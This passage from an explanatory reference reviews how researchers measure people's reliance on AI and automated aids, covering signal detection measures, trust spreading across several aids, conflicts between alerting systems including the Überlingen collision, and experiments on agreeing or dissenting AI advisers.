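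Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the advice. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into a mistake and one that repeats a mistake the person would have made anyway. But agreement can still do harm, because the bookkeeper might have looked up some of her 20 wrong answers if the model hadn't confirmed them. A researcher could detect this effect only by comparing her with operators who had the same opportunity to revise but no advice.

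The bookkeeper ends up with 153 right answers, more than the 140 she had alone but fewer than the model's 160. She could gain seven by copying the model every time, without getting any better at judging its answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss from following advice too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Its benchmark is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker with the same task.

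For the same reason, a new feature can raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the share of appropriate decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers also used a regression to test whether explanations increased how often people followed right advice more than how often they followed wrong advice. They found no measurable difference, and warned against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people recognise correct advice.

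### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from readiness to say yes more formally. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together, so researchers can compare all three on one scale. A hit is a yes when yes is correct, and a false alarm is a yes when no is correct. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

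d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The first formula gives the sensitivity, which researchers use to calculate efficiency. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who leans towards yes, positive for someone who leans towards no, and zero for someone with no bias.

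In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe give counts for a cockpit alert that warns of conflicts with other aircraft. They used a neutral threshold in one experiment and a lower one in another, which made the alert sound more readily.

| | Neutral threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 46 conflicts | 36 | 42 |
| Alerts in 34 non-conflicts | 10 | 16 |
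| Correct overall | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.64 |

With the neutral threshold, the hit rate is 0.78 and the false-alarm rate is 0.29. Their z values are 0.78 and −0.54, so d′ is 1.32 and c is −0.12. With the low threshold, the alert detects six more conflicts and produces six more false alarms, so the percentage correct doesn't change. d′ changes little, and most of the difference is in the criterion, c.

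The same formulas can measure how well an operator judges advice if the researcher treats right advice as the signal and switching as the "yes" response. RAIR is then the hit rate, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. The bookkeeper's d′ for judging the model is 0.13, compared with 0 for someone who switches at random.

### How an aid shifts the operator's criterion

An operator who has an aid also has evidence of her own, such as the client's file. In the contingent criterion model, she demands less of that evidence before answering yes if the aid has answered yes, and more if it has answered no. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, credit the model to Robinson and Sorkin (1985) and give the best criterion as

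β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability that yes is correct, given the aid's output. The operator should answer yes if her own evidence is more than β times as likely when yes is correct as when no is correct. The formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad.

Suppose yes and no are equally common and the aid is right 93 per cent of the time. After the aid answers yes, β is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The operator should override it only if her own evidence favours no by more than 13 to 1. After the aid answers no, she needs equally strong evidence for yes.

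Two aids produce four patterns of output, each with its own best criterion. This table is for two independent models that are right 90 and 70 per cent of the time, again with yes and no equally common:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Chance that yes is correct | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 79% | 0.26 |
| No | Yes | 21% | 3.9 |
| No | No | 5% | 21 |

The bookkeeper should override two yes answers only if her own evidence favours no by more than 21 to 1. If only the stronger model answers yes, she needs about 4 to 1. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent, and they would be wrong if the errors were correlated, because a second yes would then add less evidence. The researcher can avoid this assumption by counting how often yes was correct for each combination of answers.

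Measuring the operator's actual criterion for each pattern of model answers takes many cases. In a set of 200 where yes is correct for half, both models would wrongly answer yes in only about three, and her false-alarm rate after two yes answers would be calculated from those three alone. Researchers can add more cases of the rare patterns or fit a single statistical model to all the patterns together.

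An operator's response to the aid also affects where designers should set its threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alert and its operator as two noisy, partly correlated detectors. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, at which the alert performs best on its own, doesn't give the best performance from the alert and operator together. They also showed that designers could gain a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account. For example, a model that flags every client who might conceivably have to register could be useful to a bookkeeper who has time to check the flags, but harmful to one who doesn't.

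### How far aided operators fall short

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with an aid to the ideal. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, when the majority colour made up only about 52 per cent of each image. They were told, as a cover story, that the images were mineral samples and the aid was a chemical test. The aid was right 93 per cent of the time (a d′ of 3). Participants knew its accuracy and received feedback after every image. After practising both tasks, they judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. Three experiments with 36 to 40 participants each gave much the same results.

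The aid helped. It raised d′ by 0.54 on average, and participants went from about 84 to about 90 per cent correct. But they would have reached 93 per cent by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley calculated what seven ways of combining the two judgements would have achieved, given each participant's unaided sensitivity:

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight the two graded judgements by sensitivity (the ideal) | 1.00 |
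| Weight the two graded judgements equally | 0.92 |
| Use the best criterion after each yes or no from the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer yes if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Always go with whichever of the two is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Defer to the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin at every disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants therefore fell one unit of d′ short of the ideal, with an efficiency of slightly more than half. They clearly outperformed only the coin-toss strategy.

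Participants shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated c was −0.54 after a yes from the aid and 0.60 after a no, compared with best values of −1.19 and 1.19. They overrode the aid when their own impression favoured the other answer by roughly 3 to 1, when they should have waited for 13 to 1.

A model in which each person defers to the aid at random in some fixed share of disagreements fitted the data as well as the criterion account. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion account because the other model fits best when people's shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, as if people had no common tendency. Researchers could test the two accounts with cases of varying difficulty. An operator who shifts her criterion should mostly override the aid when her own evidence is strong, while one who defers at random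 should override it equally often whether or not she is sure. In the bookkeeper's case, confidence ratings on the first answers could also help distinguish the two accounts.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants did no better with the number than without it, even though they could have used a simple rule such as deferring to the aid when the number was high. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether presenting the aid's output differently would help and found that the format had no effect on how much participants depended on the aid.

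*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found the same shortfall in security screening as with coloured dots, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found performance closest to the least efficient strategies. The shortfall depends on the quality of the aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people were nearly optimal with an aid close to chance and highly inefficient with a very reliable one. Someone who underuses every aid loses little when the aid is poor. This is a reason for concern about operators of AI models that are right more than 90 per cent of the time, although all these experiments gave people only one aid.

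### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm gives the operator information even when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in his narrower sense is not acting when it is silent. (Elsewhere in this reference, reliance means following advice of any kind.)

A single agreement rate combines compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, with reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. Suppose an alarm sounds in 50 of 200 cases. One operator acts on 40 of the 50 alarms and also acts in 15 of the 150 silent cases. Another acts on only 25 alarms and never acts when the alarm is silent. Both follow the alarm in 175 cases, so their agreement rates are the same, 87.5 per cent. But the first operator has 80 per cent compliance and 90 per cent reliance, while the second has 50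 per cent compliance and 100 per cent reliance.

According to Wickens and Colcombe, false alarms tend to reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect) and misses tend to reduce reliance. In their experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. When the alert threshold was low, there were four false alarms for every miss. Compliance fell, but the pilots got better at the cursor task, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. This suggests that researchers often have to infer reliance from what operators do with the attention they save.

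The distinction between compliance (following a yes) and reliance (following a no) still applies to a language model, even though the model answers no instead of staying silent. A cautious model's no is much stronger evidence than its yes, so the bookkeeper's compliance should be lower than her reliance. A researcher who reports only her overall rate of following the model would miss this difference.

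Compliance also doesn't measure discrimination. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search simulated radar images for a target with an aid that stated its confidence. The aid never missed a target, so they scored compliance as the number of times a participant reported one. With clear images, compliance was 18.4 out of 24 when the aid stated 75 per cent confidence and 8.2 when it stated 25 per cent. The false alarm rate rose from 26 per cent at low confidence to 63 per cent at high confidence, and the hit rate works out at 59 and 81 per cent respectively. Both rates would rise if participants had lowered their criterion for reporting a target. Some shift was justified, because targets were three times as common when the aid stated high confidence.

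### Several advisers scored as one majority

All these measures need a single piece of advice that the operator can follow or override. When several AIs advise the operator, a researcher can treat their majority answer as the advice and calculate RAIR, RSR and the other measures as before. Tsuchiya and Baba, for instance, recorded both the majority answer and each AI's prediction for every case in their experiment.

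Scoring operators against the majority output discards a good deal of information. It treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote of five. Suppose an operator first answers yes and keeps that answer after two models output no and one outputs yes. She is scored as relying on herself, though she may have relied on the model that agreed with her.

The score can also make it look as if an operator exercised judgement when she did not. If three independent models are right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, an operator who always copies the most accurate one will match the majority in 87 per cent of cases and override it in the other 13 per cent. She will be right in 62 per cent of those overrides. The researcher would conclude that she usually follows the majority and has some talent for spotting its mistakes. This matters less in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, because all the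 AIs were equally accurate and participants had less reason to prefer one.

The alternative is to model each adviser's vote separately. Logistic regression does this for yes-or-no answers by predicting the log odds that the final answer is yes:

log odds of yes = b + w₀·first + w₁·vote₁ + w₂·vote₂ + w₃·vote₃

The first answer and each vote count as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and b is the operator's general leaning towards yes. If she nearly always copies the strongest model, w₁ will be large and the other weights close to zero. If she always copies it, w₁ has no finite estimate, and the researcher needs a version of the method that penalises extreme weights. If she counts votes, the three models' weights will be about equal.

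The researcher can compare the operator's weights with those of the ideal combiner, which weights the strongest of these three models about 2.6 times as heavily as each of the others. Only the ratios between weights are comparable, because inconsistency makes all of an operator's weights smaller.

This regression assumes that each model's vote has the same effect regardless of how the others vote, so it would miss an operator who defers to the models only when they are unanimous. To capture this pattern, the researcher can add a term that is +1 when all the models answer yes, −1 when all answer no and 0 otherwise. Estimating that term along with the separate weights requires enough cases in which the models disagree, and each model must be the lone dissenter in some of them.

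## Operators with several alarms or automated aids

Suppose the bookkeeper catches the second model inventing a tax rule, and for the next week she also double-checks the third model's answers, though that model has done nothing wrong. A regression with a separate weight for each model would show that the third model had lost influence, but not why. Human factors researchers have studied the same reaction in people who work with several alarms or automated aids. An operator has component-specific trust if she judges each aid on its own record, and system-wide trust if one aid's failures lower her trust in the others.

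Early experiments found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes how Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s. Participants could control the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave them to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two. Later experiments, in which people watched aircraft gauges, mostly found the opposite.

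### The gauge experiments

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants monitor two gauges, each with its own automated aid, while tracking a moving target during a simulated drone flight. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. Keller and Rice concluded that participants had merged their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

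With only two gauges, however, the faulty aid made up half the system, and the tracking task may have left people too busy to judge each aid separately. In 2010 Rice and Geels dropped the tracking task and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an aid that missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Rice and colleagues report that distrust still spread to the perfect aids.

Perhaps the participants didn't know which aid was at fault. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70 or 100 per cent reliable, and gave participants information and feedback about the aids. The information and feedback improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with the aids still suggested that trust was largely system-wide.

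*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges, in which the faulty aid was an even smaller part of the system. The first aid was 70 per cent reliable, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. The other seven aids were perfect. Both kinds of error reduced dependence on the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. This was true of compliance (acting on an alarm) and also of reliance in the narrow sense (not acting when the alarm is silent), which with a single alarm tends to suffer more from misses. False alarms may be harder to overlook, because the operator checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong, whereas she may never learn about a miss.

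Adding gauges also tests whether people form one estimate of reliability for the whole system. If they simply averaged, a 70 per cent reliable aid and a perfect one would both seem 85 per cent reliable. With one 70 per cent aid and the rest perfect, every aid would seem 92.5 per cent reliable in a set of four and about 96 per cent in a set of eight. The loss of trust in each perfect aid should therefore shrink from 15 points with two gauges to about 4 with eight. A larger loss with eight gauges would mean that operators give the faulty aid more weight than each of the others.

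### What dependence shows and what trust ratings show

The perfect aid is the best place to look for system-wide trust, because its own record gives people no reason to follow it less. Researchers compare how often people agree with it when its neighbour is also perfect and when its neighbour is faulty. Suppose people agree with a perfect aid on 96 per cent of trials when both aids are perfect. After one aid becomes faulty, the results might look like this:

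| Pattern | Agreement with the perfect aid | Agreement with the faulty aid | First drop divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-specific | 96% | 80% | 0 |
| Mixed | 91% | 81% | 0.33 |
| System-wide | 86% | 86% | 1 |

In the mixed pattern, people clearly tell the two aids apart but still follow the perfect one less than they would if the other aid were more reliable. A researcher who ran only the condition with a faulty aid would see 91 and 81 per cent and might call this component-specific trust. Lopez and colleagues cite a drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw with a similar result. Feedback on each component stopped people from trusting all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

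Agreement rates also include trials on which people would have given the same answer without the aid. On an easy task, distrust could therefore spread widely and hardly change the rates. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording whether people check the evidence before accepting the aid's recommendation.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports a study that collected trust ratings as well as both kinds of behaviour. In a simulator, 161 students supervised four drones that flew to targets on their own. At each target, software identified a vehicle in a photograph as enemy or friendly, and the student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the identification without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy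 beforehand and received feedback after every response.

Without this information, students with a faulty drone rated all four drones about equally trustworthy and checked their photographs about equally often. With it, they rated the faulty drone less trustworthy than the other three. But their accuracy improved only slightly, and it varied across the four drones in a similar way to the uninformed students' accuracy. Shaw concludes that the information led people towards component-specific trust but did not improve their performance.

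A trust rating for each component therefore can't replace a measure of dependence. The students could have repeated on the questionnaire what they had been told about the drones, without having used that information during the task. Rating several aids side by side also prompts people to compare them, which they may not have done while they worked.

### When spreading distrust is reasonable

Researchers usually treat system-wide trust as an error. Lopez and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust made people perform worse with every subsystem, reliable or not. But they also mention a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work. An operator there should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable.

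One aid's failure can also lower people's trust in other aids. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen from −3 to +3. Those who read about the mistake trusted the masks much less than those whose imaginary flight had gone smoothly, and they also trusted the other devices less. A second survey of 120 people found the same pattern with a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full.

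The passengers had no information about the autopilot. A failed oxygen mask might mean that the airline neglects its maintenance, so it was reasonable to trust the autopilot a little less. Of the personal characteristics that Rice and colleagues measured, only negative feelings about failing automation predicted how far the distrust spread. These feelings accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in spread among people who read about the failure on the flight and 18 per cent among those who read about the faulty fuel light. Some of the spread may therefore come more from annoyance than from inference.

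Even in a gauge experiment, an ideal learner would at first let each aid's record affect her estimate for the others. Suppose she has seen ten cases from each of two aids, and one was right in all ten while the other was right in seven. If she expects the aids to be similar, she might count their joint record of 85 per cent as ten further cases of each. Her estimate is then (10 + 8.5)/20, or 92.5 per cent, for the perfect aid and 77.5 per cent for the faulty one. After a hundred cases of each with the same success rates, the estimates would be 98.6 and 71.4 per cent. The influence of one aid's record on her estimate for the other almost disappears as she sees more of each aid.

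The published results partly fit this account. Lopez and colleagues note that most experiments give people less than about an hour with the system, and that three of the few experiments that found component-specific trust ran over several days. But the account can't explain why distrust spread among people who knew how reliable each aid was. Those results are the best evidence that system-wide trust is a mistake and not just caution. A researcher could compare the bookkeeper with an ideal learner who has the same prior expectations, and count as error only the distrust she shows beyond that learner's.

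How much one AI model's failure should affect trust in another depends on what the two models have in common. If the second model's invented rule came from a website that the third also searches, the bookkeeper is right to check the third. If the second model misread a number in the client's file, the mistake is much weaker evidence against the third.

### Different-looking aids and experienced operators

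The aids in the gauge experiments did the same kind of job on the same screen, so people may have seen them as parts of one device. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the aids look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which half the participants had four similar drones and the other half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both groups.

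Lopez and colleagues gave the components separate identities instead. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. They could move the sliders themselves or hand a room over to a voice assistant. Half of them had a single assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation made no errors in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, it got only 60 per cent of the living-room tasks right but still made no errors in the other rooms. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block.

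| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (mean) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials in which people automated the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials in which people automated the other rooms (mean) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by about 19 points, so distrust had not spread. The living room's failures may have made the other rooms look better by comparison. People may also have still been learning how good the assistants were, since they gave perfect automation fewer than 50 points after the first block. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that separate voices would have protected trust in the perfect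 aids in the gauge experiments, where distrust did spread.

The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how people used the automation, and Lopez and colleagues conclude that it influenced trust more than behaviour. But use of the reliable rooms rose by 17 points with one voice and hardly changed with four, a pattern similar to that of the trust ratings. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect on use, because each group had 41 people and individuals differed widely.

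Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found that one aid can raise or lower people's trust in another. Participants worked with two aids that monitored ground vehicles searching an office building for critical signals. They adjusted to how good each aid was, but when the two differed in reliability, each also affected how much people trusted and followed the other. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether participants believed the aids were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. A researcher who looks only for a drop in trust could therefore miss an increase.

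The students in Lopez and colleagues' experiment could also work at their own pace and faced no consequences when the lights were wrong. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people need this kind of freedom in order to treat each component separately. Rice and Geels still found system-wide trust after removing the second task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation.

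Most participants in this research were students with little experience of the systems. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, who put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, and one drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios. The pilots had to watch for errors, report anything unusual and choose a drone for a strike. The unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference either.

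Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. The task may also have helped, because pilots who have to report which drone misbehaved must keep track of each of the four separately. If that explains the result, an employer could ask the bookkeeper to log each model's mistakes under its name, however experienced she is. Researchers could test this by giving novices the same reporting task.

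### Finding conflicts before testing an operator

In the gauge experiments, each aid monitors its own gauge, so the aids never contradict one another. The bookkeeper's models can, because they answer the same question, and so can two alarms for the same danger. (The next section covers experiments on disagreement among AI advisers.) In aviation, engineers have used the alarms' design alone to work out when such conflicts will occur.

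Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, trace conflicts between alerting systems mainly to differences in logic and sensor errors. They describe the situation as a point in a space whose dimensions are the quantities the systems measure, such as distance and speed. Each system's rule defines the region of this space where it gives an alert. If the point lies in only one system's region, the two systems disagree even if their measurements are perfect.

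Kuchar illustrated this with one system that measures the time to impact and another that measures distance. Suppose the first sounds when impact is less than 30 seconds away and the second when the other aircraft is less than 2 nautical miles away. An aircraft that closes at 240 knots covers 2 miles in 30 seconds, so both alarms sound together. At 480 knots, the time alarm sounds at 4 miles and the distance alarm follows 15 seconds later. At 120 knots, the distance alarm sounds first and the time alarm follows 30 seconds later. An engineer can therefore predict which alarm will sound first, and how long the other will take to follow, without testing pilots in a simulator.

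The analyst has to treat sensor errors as probabilities. Suppose both systems use the same 2-mile rule but their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles. When the true distance is exactly 2 miles, each system has an even chance of sounding, so they disagree half the time. At 2.1 miles they disagree 27 per cent of the time, and at 2.3 miles only about 0.3 per cent. These disagreements occur mostly near the threshold, which a fast aircraft soon passes. Disagreements caused by different logic can last much longer, as the example with two different rules shows.

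Not all of these conflicts are dangerous. To find the ones that can lead to disaster, Song's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, added a model of how the situation develops over time. Song applied the analysis to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, and to a proposed second system with the same purpose. The analysis identified conditions on the manoeuvres the new system could recommend without conflicting with TCAS, which designers can use to remove conflicts before pilots have to resolve them.

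Kuchar describes other ways to avoid conflicts between systems. One system can switch off when the other takes over, for example at the start of an approach to parallel runways. The systems can also monitor different aircraft, or one can give commands while the other only shows where the danger is. All three methods have drawbacks. If a system sounds an alarm just before it switches off, and the system that takes over does not classify the situation as dangerous, the pilot gets contradictory information one after the other instead of at the same time. Two systems that monitor different aircraft can still give incompatible instructions for avoiding them.

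A language model's rule for answering tax questions can't be written in terms of speed and distance, but a researcher can run all three models on several hundred old cases and record where their answers differ. She can then rerun the cases with small changes, such as a turnover slightly above or below the registration limit. If one model still uses last year's limit, its answers will differ from the others' for every firm with a turnover between the old and new limits, which is a difference in logic. If one model misreads a figure in a scanned invoice, the problem is closer to a sensor error, and a second scan may remove it. The researcher then knows which conflicts to expect before she recruits any bookkeepers, and can choose her test cases accordingly.

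### Displayed and perceived conflict

This kind of analysis finds displayed conflict, meaning that the systems give the operator inconsistent information. Perceived conflict exists when the operator believes the information is inconsistent, and either kind of conflict can occur without the other.

The two ground-proximity systems that Kuchar describes are an example. For a while the newer one is warning and the older one is silent, but pilots know this order is intended and don't regard it as abnormal. He was more concerned about one system raising its estimate of the danger while the other lowers it, because the pilot then has to decide which trend is correct.

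A pilot with only one alarm can also perceive a conflict, between the alarm and the traffic display. Aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways fly side by side, and an alarm has to warn a pilot if the neighbouring aircraft turns towards him. In a simulator study for a 1996 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Pritchett examined why pilots in this situation did not comply with the alarm's commands. They failed to comply when their traffic display did not support the collision alert. For example, an alarm might react to a turn that has only just begun, while a display that shows only positions still shows the neighbour on its proper path. The pilot would then see no reason to break off the landing.

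A pilot may override an alarm after weighing it against a display that leaves out what the alarm detected. A table of followed and overridden advice would count this as underreliance. More training to obey alarms might raise compliance, but so might a display that shows what triggered the alarm. A researcher can test whether the missing information explains the override by adding it to the display for half the pilots. The researcher can measure displayed conflict from the systems' logs, but measuring perceived conflict requires stopping the simulation and asking pilots whether the sources agree.

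The bookkeeper may see a conflict between two models that give the same answer in different words. She may also miss a real conflict if all three models answer yes but two of the answers rely on rules that can't both apply. A log of the final answers would show agreement in both cases.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the sequence of events in a 2004 report.

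Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so. Seven seconds later, TCAS in the Tupolev issued a command to climb, while TCAS in the Boeing issued a command to descend. The two units coordinate their commands so that the aircraft move apart vertically. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The controller, who could not see these commands on his radar screen, again told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They continued down, and the two descending aircraft collided.

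Four years earlier, Kuchar had described this problem, with one system commanding a climb while another commands a descent, and had written that some form of prioritisation was necessary. At Überlingen the crew faced the same contradiction, although one of the two sources was a person. The cockpit recording shows that they noticed it, because one pilot points out the TCAS command to climb and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The failure was therefore in how they weighed the two instructions.

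The sources also deserved different weights. TCAS had exchanged data with the other aircraft, including which way that aircraft would be told to go, while the controller did not know that TCAS had intervened. His instruction would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed level. Once the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew could no longer judge the controller's advice without knowing what the Boeing's crew had been told to do.

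The investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite, so pilots don't have to weigh the two in the few seconds when it matters.

The controller gave his instruction first and repeated it after the crew had begun to descend. The crew may have favoured the controller, the first instruction or the manoeuvre under way, so the accident alone can't show how much weight they gave to controllers in general. In a simulator, researchers could separate these explanations by having TCAS issue its instruction first in half the trials and by varying whether the controller repeats his.

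## Experiments on agreement and disagreement among AI advisers

Since 2023, experimenters have begun to measure what people do when they can see whether AI advisers agree. Pilots now have a rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller disagree, but a bookkeeper who uses three language models has no rule for which one to follow, even though she may see them conflict every week.

Agreement among models helps the operator only if it predicts whether their advice is correct. If the models are right more often when they agree, she should follow them more readily then and check their advice more carefully when they disagree. But people may also respond to agreement that predicts nothing. So when participants follow a unanimous panel more often than a divided one, the researcher still has to check whether the unanimous panel was right more often.

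### One adviser and a dissenter

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide which of 20 short reviews of Chicago hotels were real. The real reviews came from a travel website, and paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the fakes. The adviser was a simple text classifier that was right on about 87 per cent of such reviews but on only 12 of the 20 in the experiment. Reingold and colleagues had chosen reviews on which a second model, a small neural network, disagreed with the classifier, and had balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers.

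All four groups saw the classifier's answer. The first saw only that, while the second also saw the words supporting it highlighted in the review. The third saw those highlights, then a line reporting that another model predicted the opposite, with that model's supporting words also highlighted. The fourth saw words for and against the answer, all from the first model.

People who saw the dissenting model followed fewer of the classifier's eight wrong answers than people who saw only the words supporting the classifier's answer. They also followed fewer than the fourth group, which had also seen evidence on both sides. So an opposing verdict from another model reduced how often people followed wrong answers, in a way that opposing words from the same model did not.

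Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that the dissent did more than make people reject good advice, since that would have lowered accuracy. But their experiment was unlikely to detect such a loss. If the dissent made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow the classifier on every review, they would gain an average of 1.2 correct answers on the eight reviews it got wrong and lose 1.8 on the twelve it got right. Their accuracy would drop by only 3 points, which is hard to tell from chance with about 45 people in each group. The result is therefore as consistent with a general loss of trust as with a better ability to tell good advice from bad, and the group that saw the dissent reported the least trust in the AI.

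Reingold and colleagues also found a way to train a model that disagrees with the adviser on almost any given review. They label the review with the opposite of the adviser's answer, add it to a set of training examples, and train a new model on the set. With 320 training examples, the new model gave the opposite answer 91 per cent of the time and was still right on 84 per cent of test reviews. A bookkeeper who saw a dissent produced this way on every question might become more careful in general, but she couldn't use it to decide which questions need more care, because every question would have one.

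### A second opinion on every case

The two hotel-review models never agreed on the reviews chosen for that experiment, so it can't show the effect of agreement. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) included both agreement and disagreement. In that study, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15. Second opinions came from crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

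From 34 such workers, Lu and colleagues picked the three who agreed with the AI most often (77 per cent of the time on average), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30 per cent). On every review, participants in three groups saw the AI's answer and the judgement of a worker from one of these sets. A control group saw only the AI's answer.

Second opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. In all three groups overreliance fell and underreliance rose, and both changes were largest with the workers who disagreed most. Accuracy did not change significantly. Lu and colleagues also fitted a regression to the individual decisions. For the workers who usually agreed with the AI, its coefficients imply the following chances that a typical participant follows the AI on a typical review:

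| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A second opinion that disagreed with the AI lowered the rate at which people followed the AI by 20 points when the AI was right and by 24 when it was wrong, so it did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. Surprisingly, a second opinion that agreed did not make people follow the AI more often. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often with an agreeing second opinion than with none. Participants who had seen several disagreements may have come to trust the AI less on every review, much as distrust of one aid spread to the others in the gauge experiments.

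Some of the second opinions were also unreliable. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 reviews. A worker who agreed with it on 6 reviews could therefore be right on at most 11: the 5 that the AI got wrong and the 6 on which they agreed, if the AI was right on all 6. The workers who disagreed most thus averaged at most 55 per cent correct. Participants could not have known this. Those who saw these workers' judgements overrode more correct advice than the control group but were more confident in their own correct answers.

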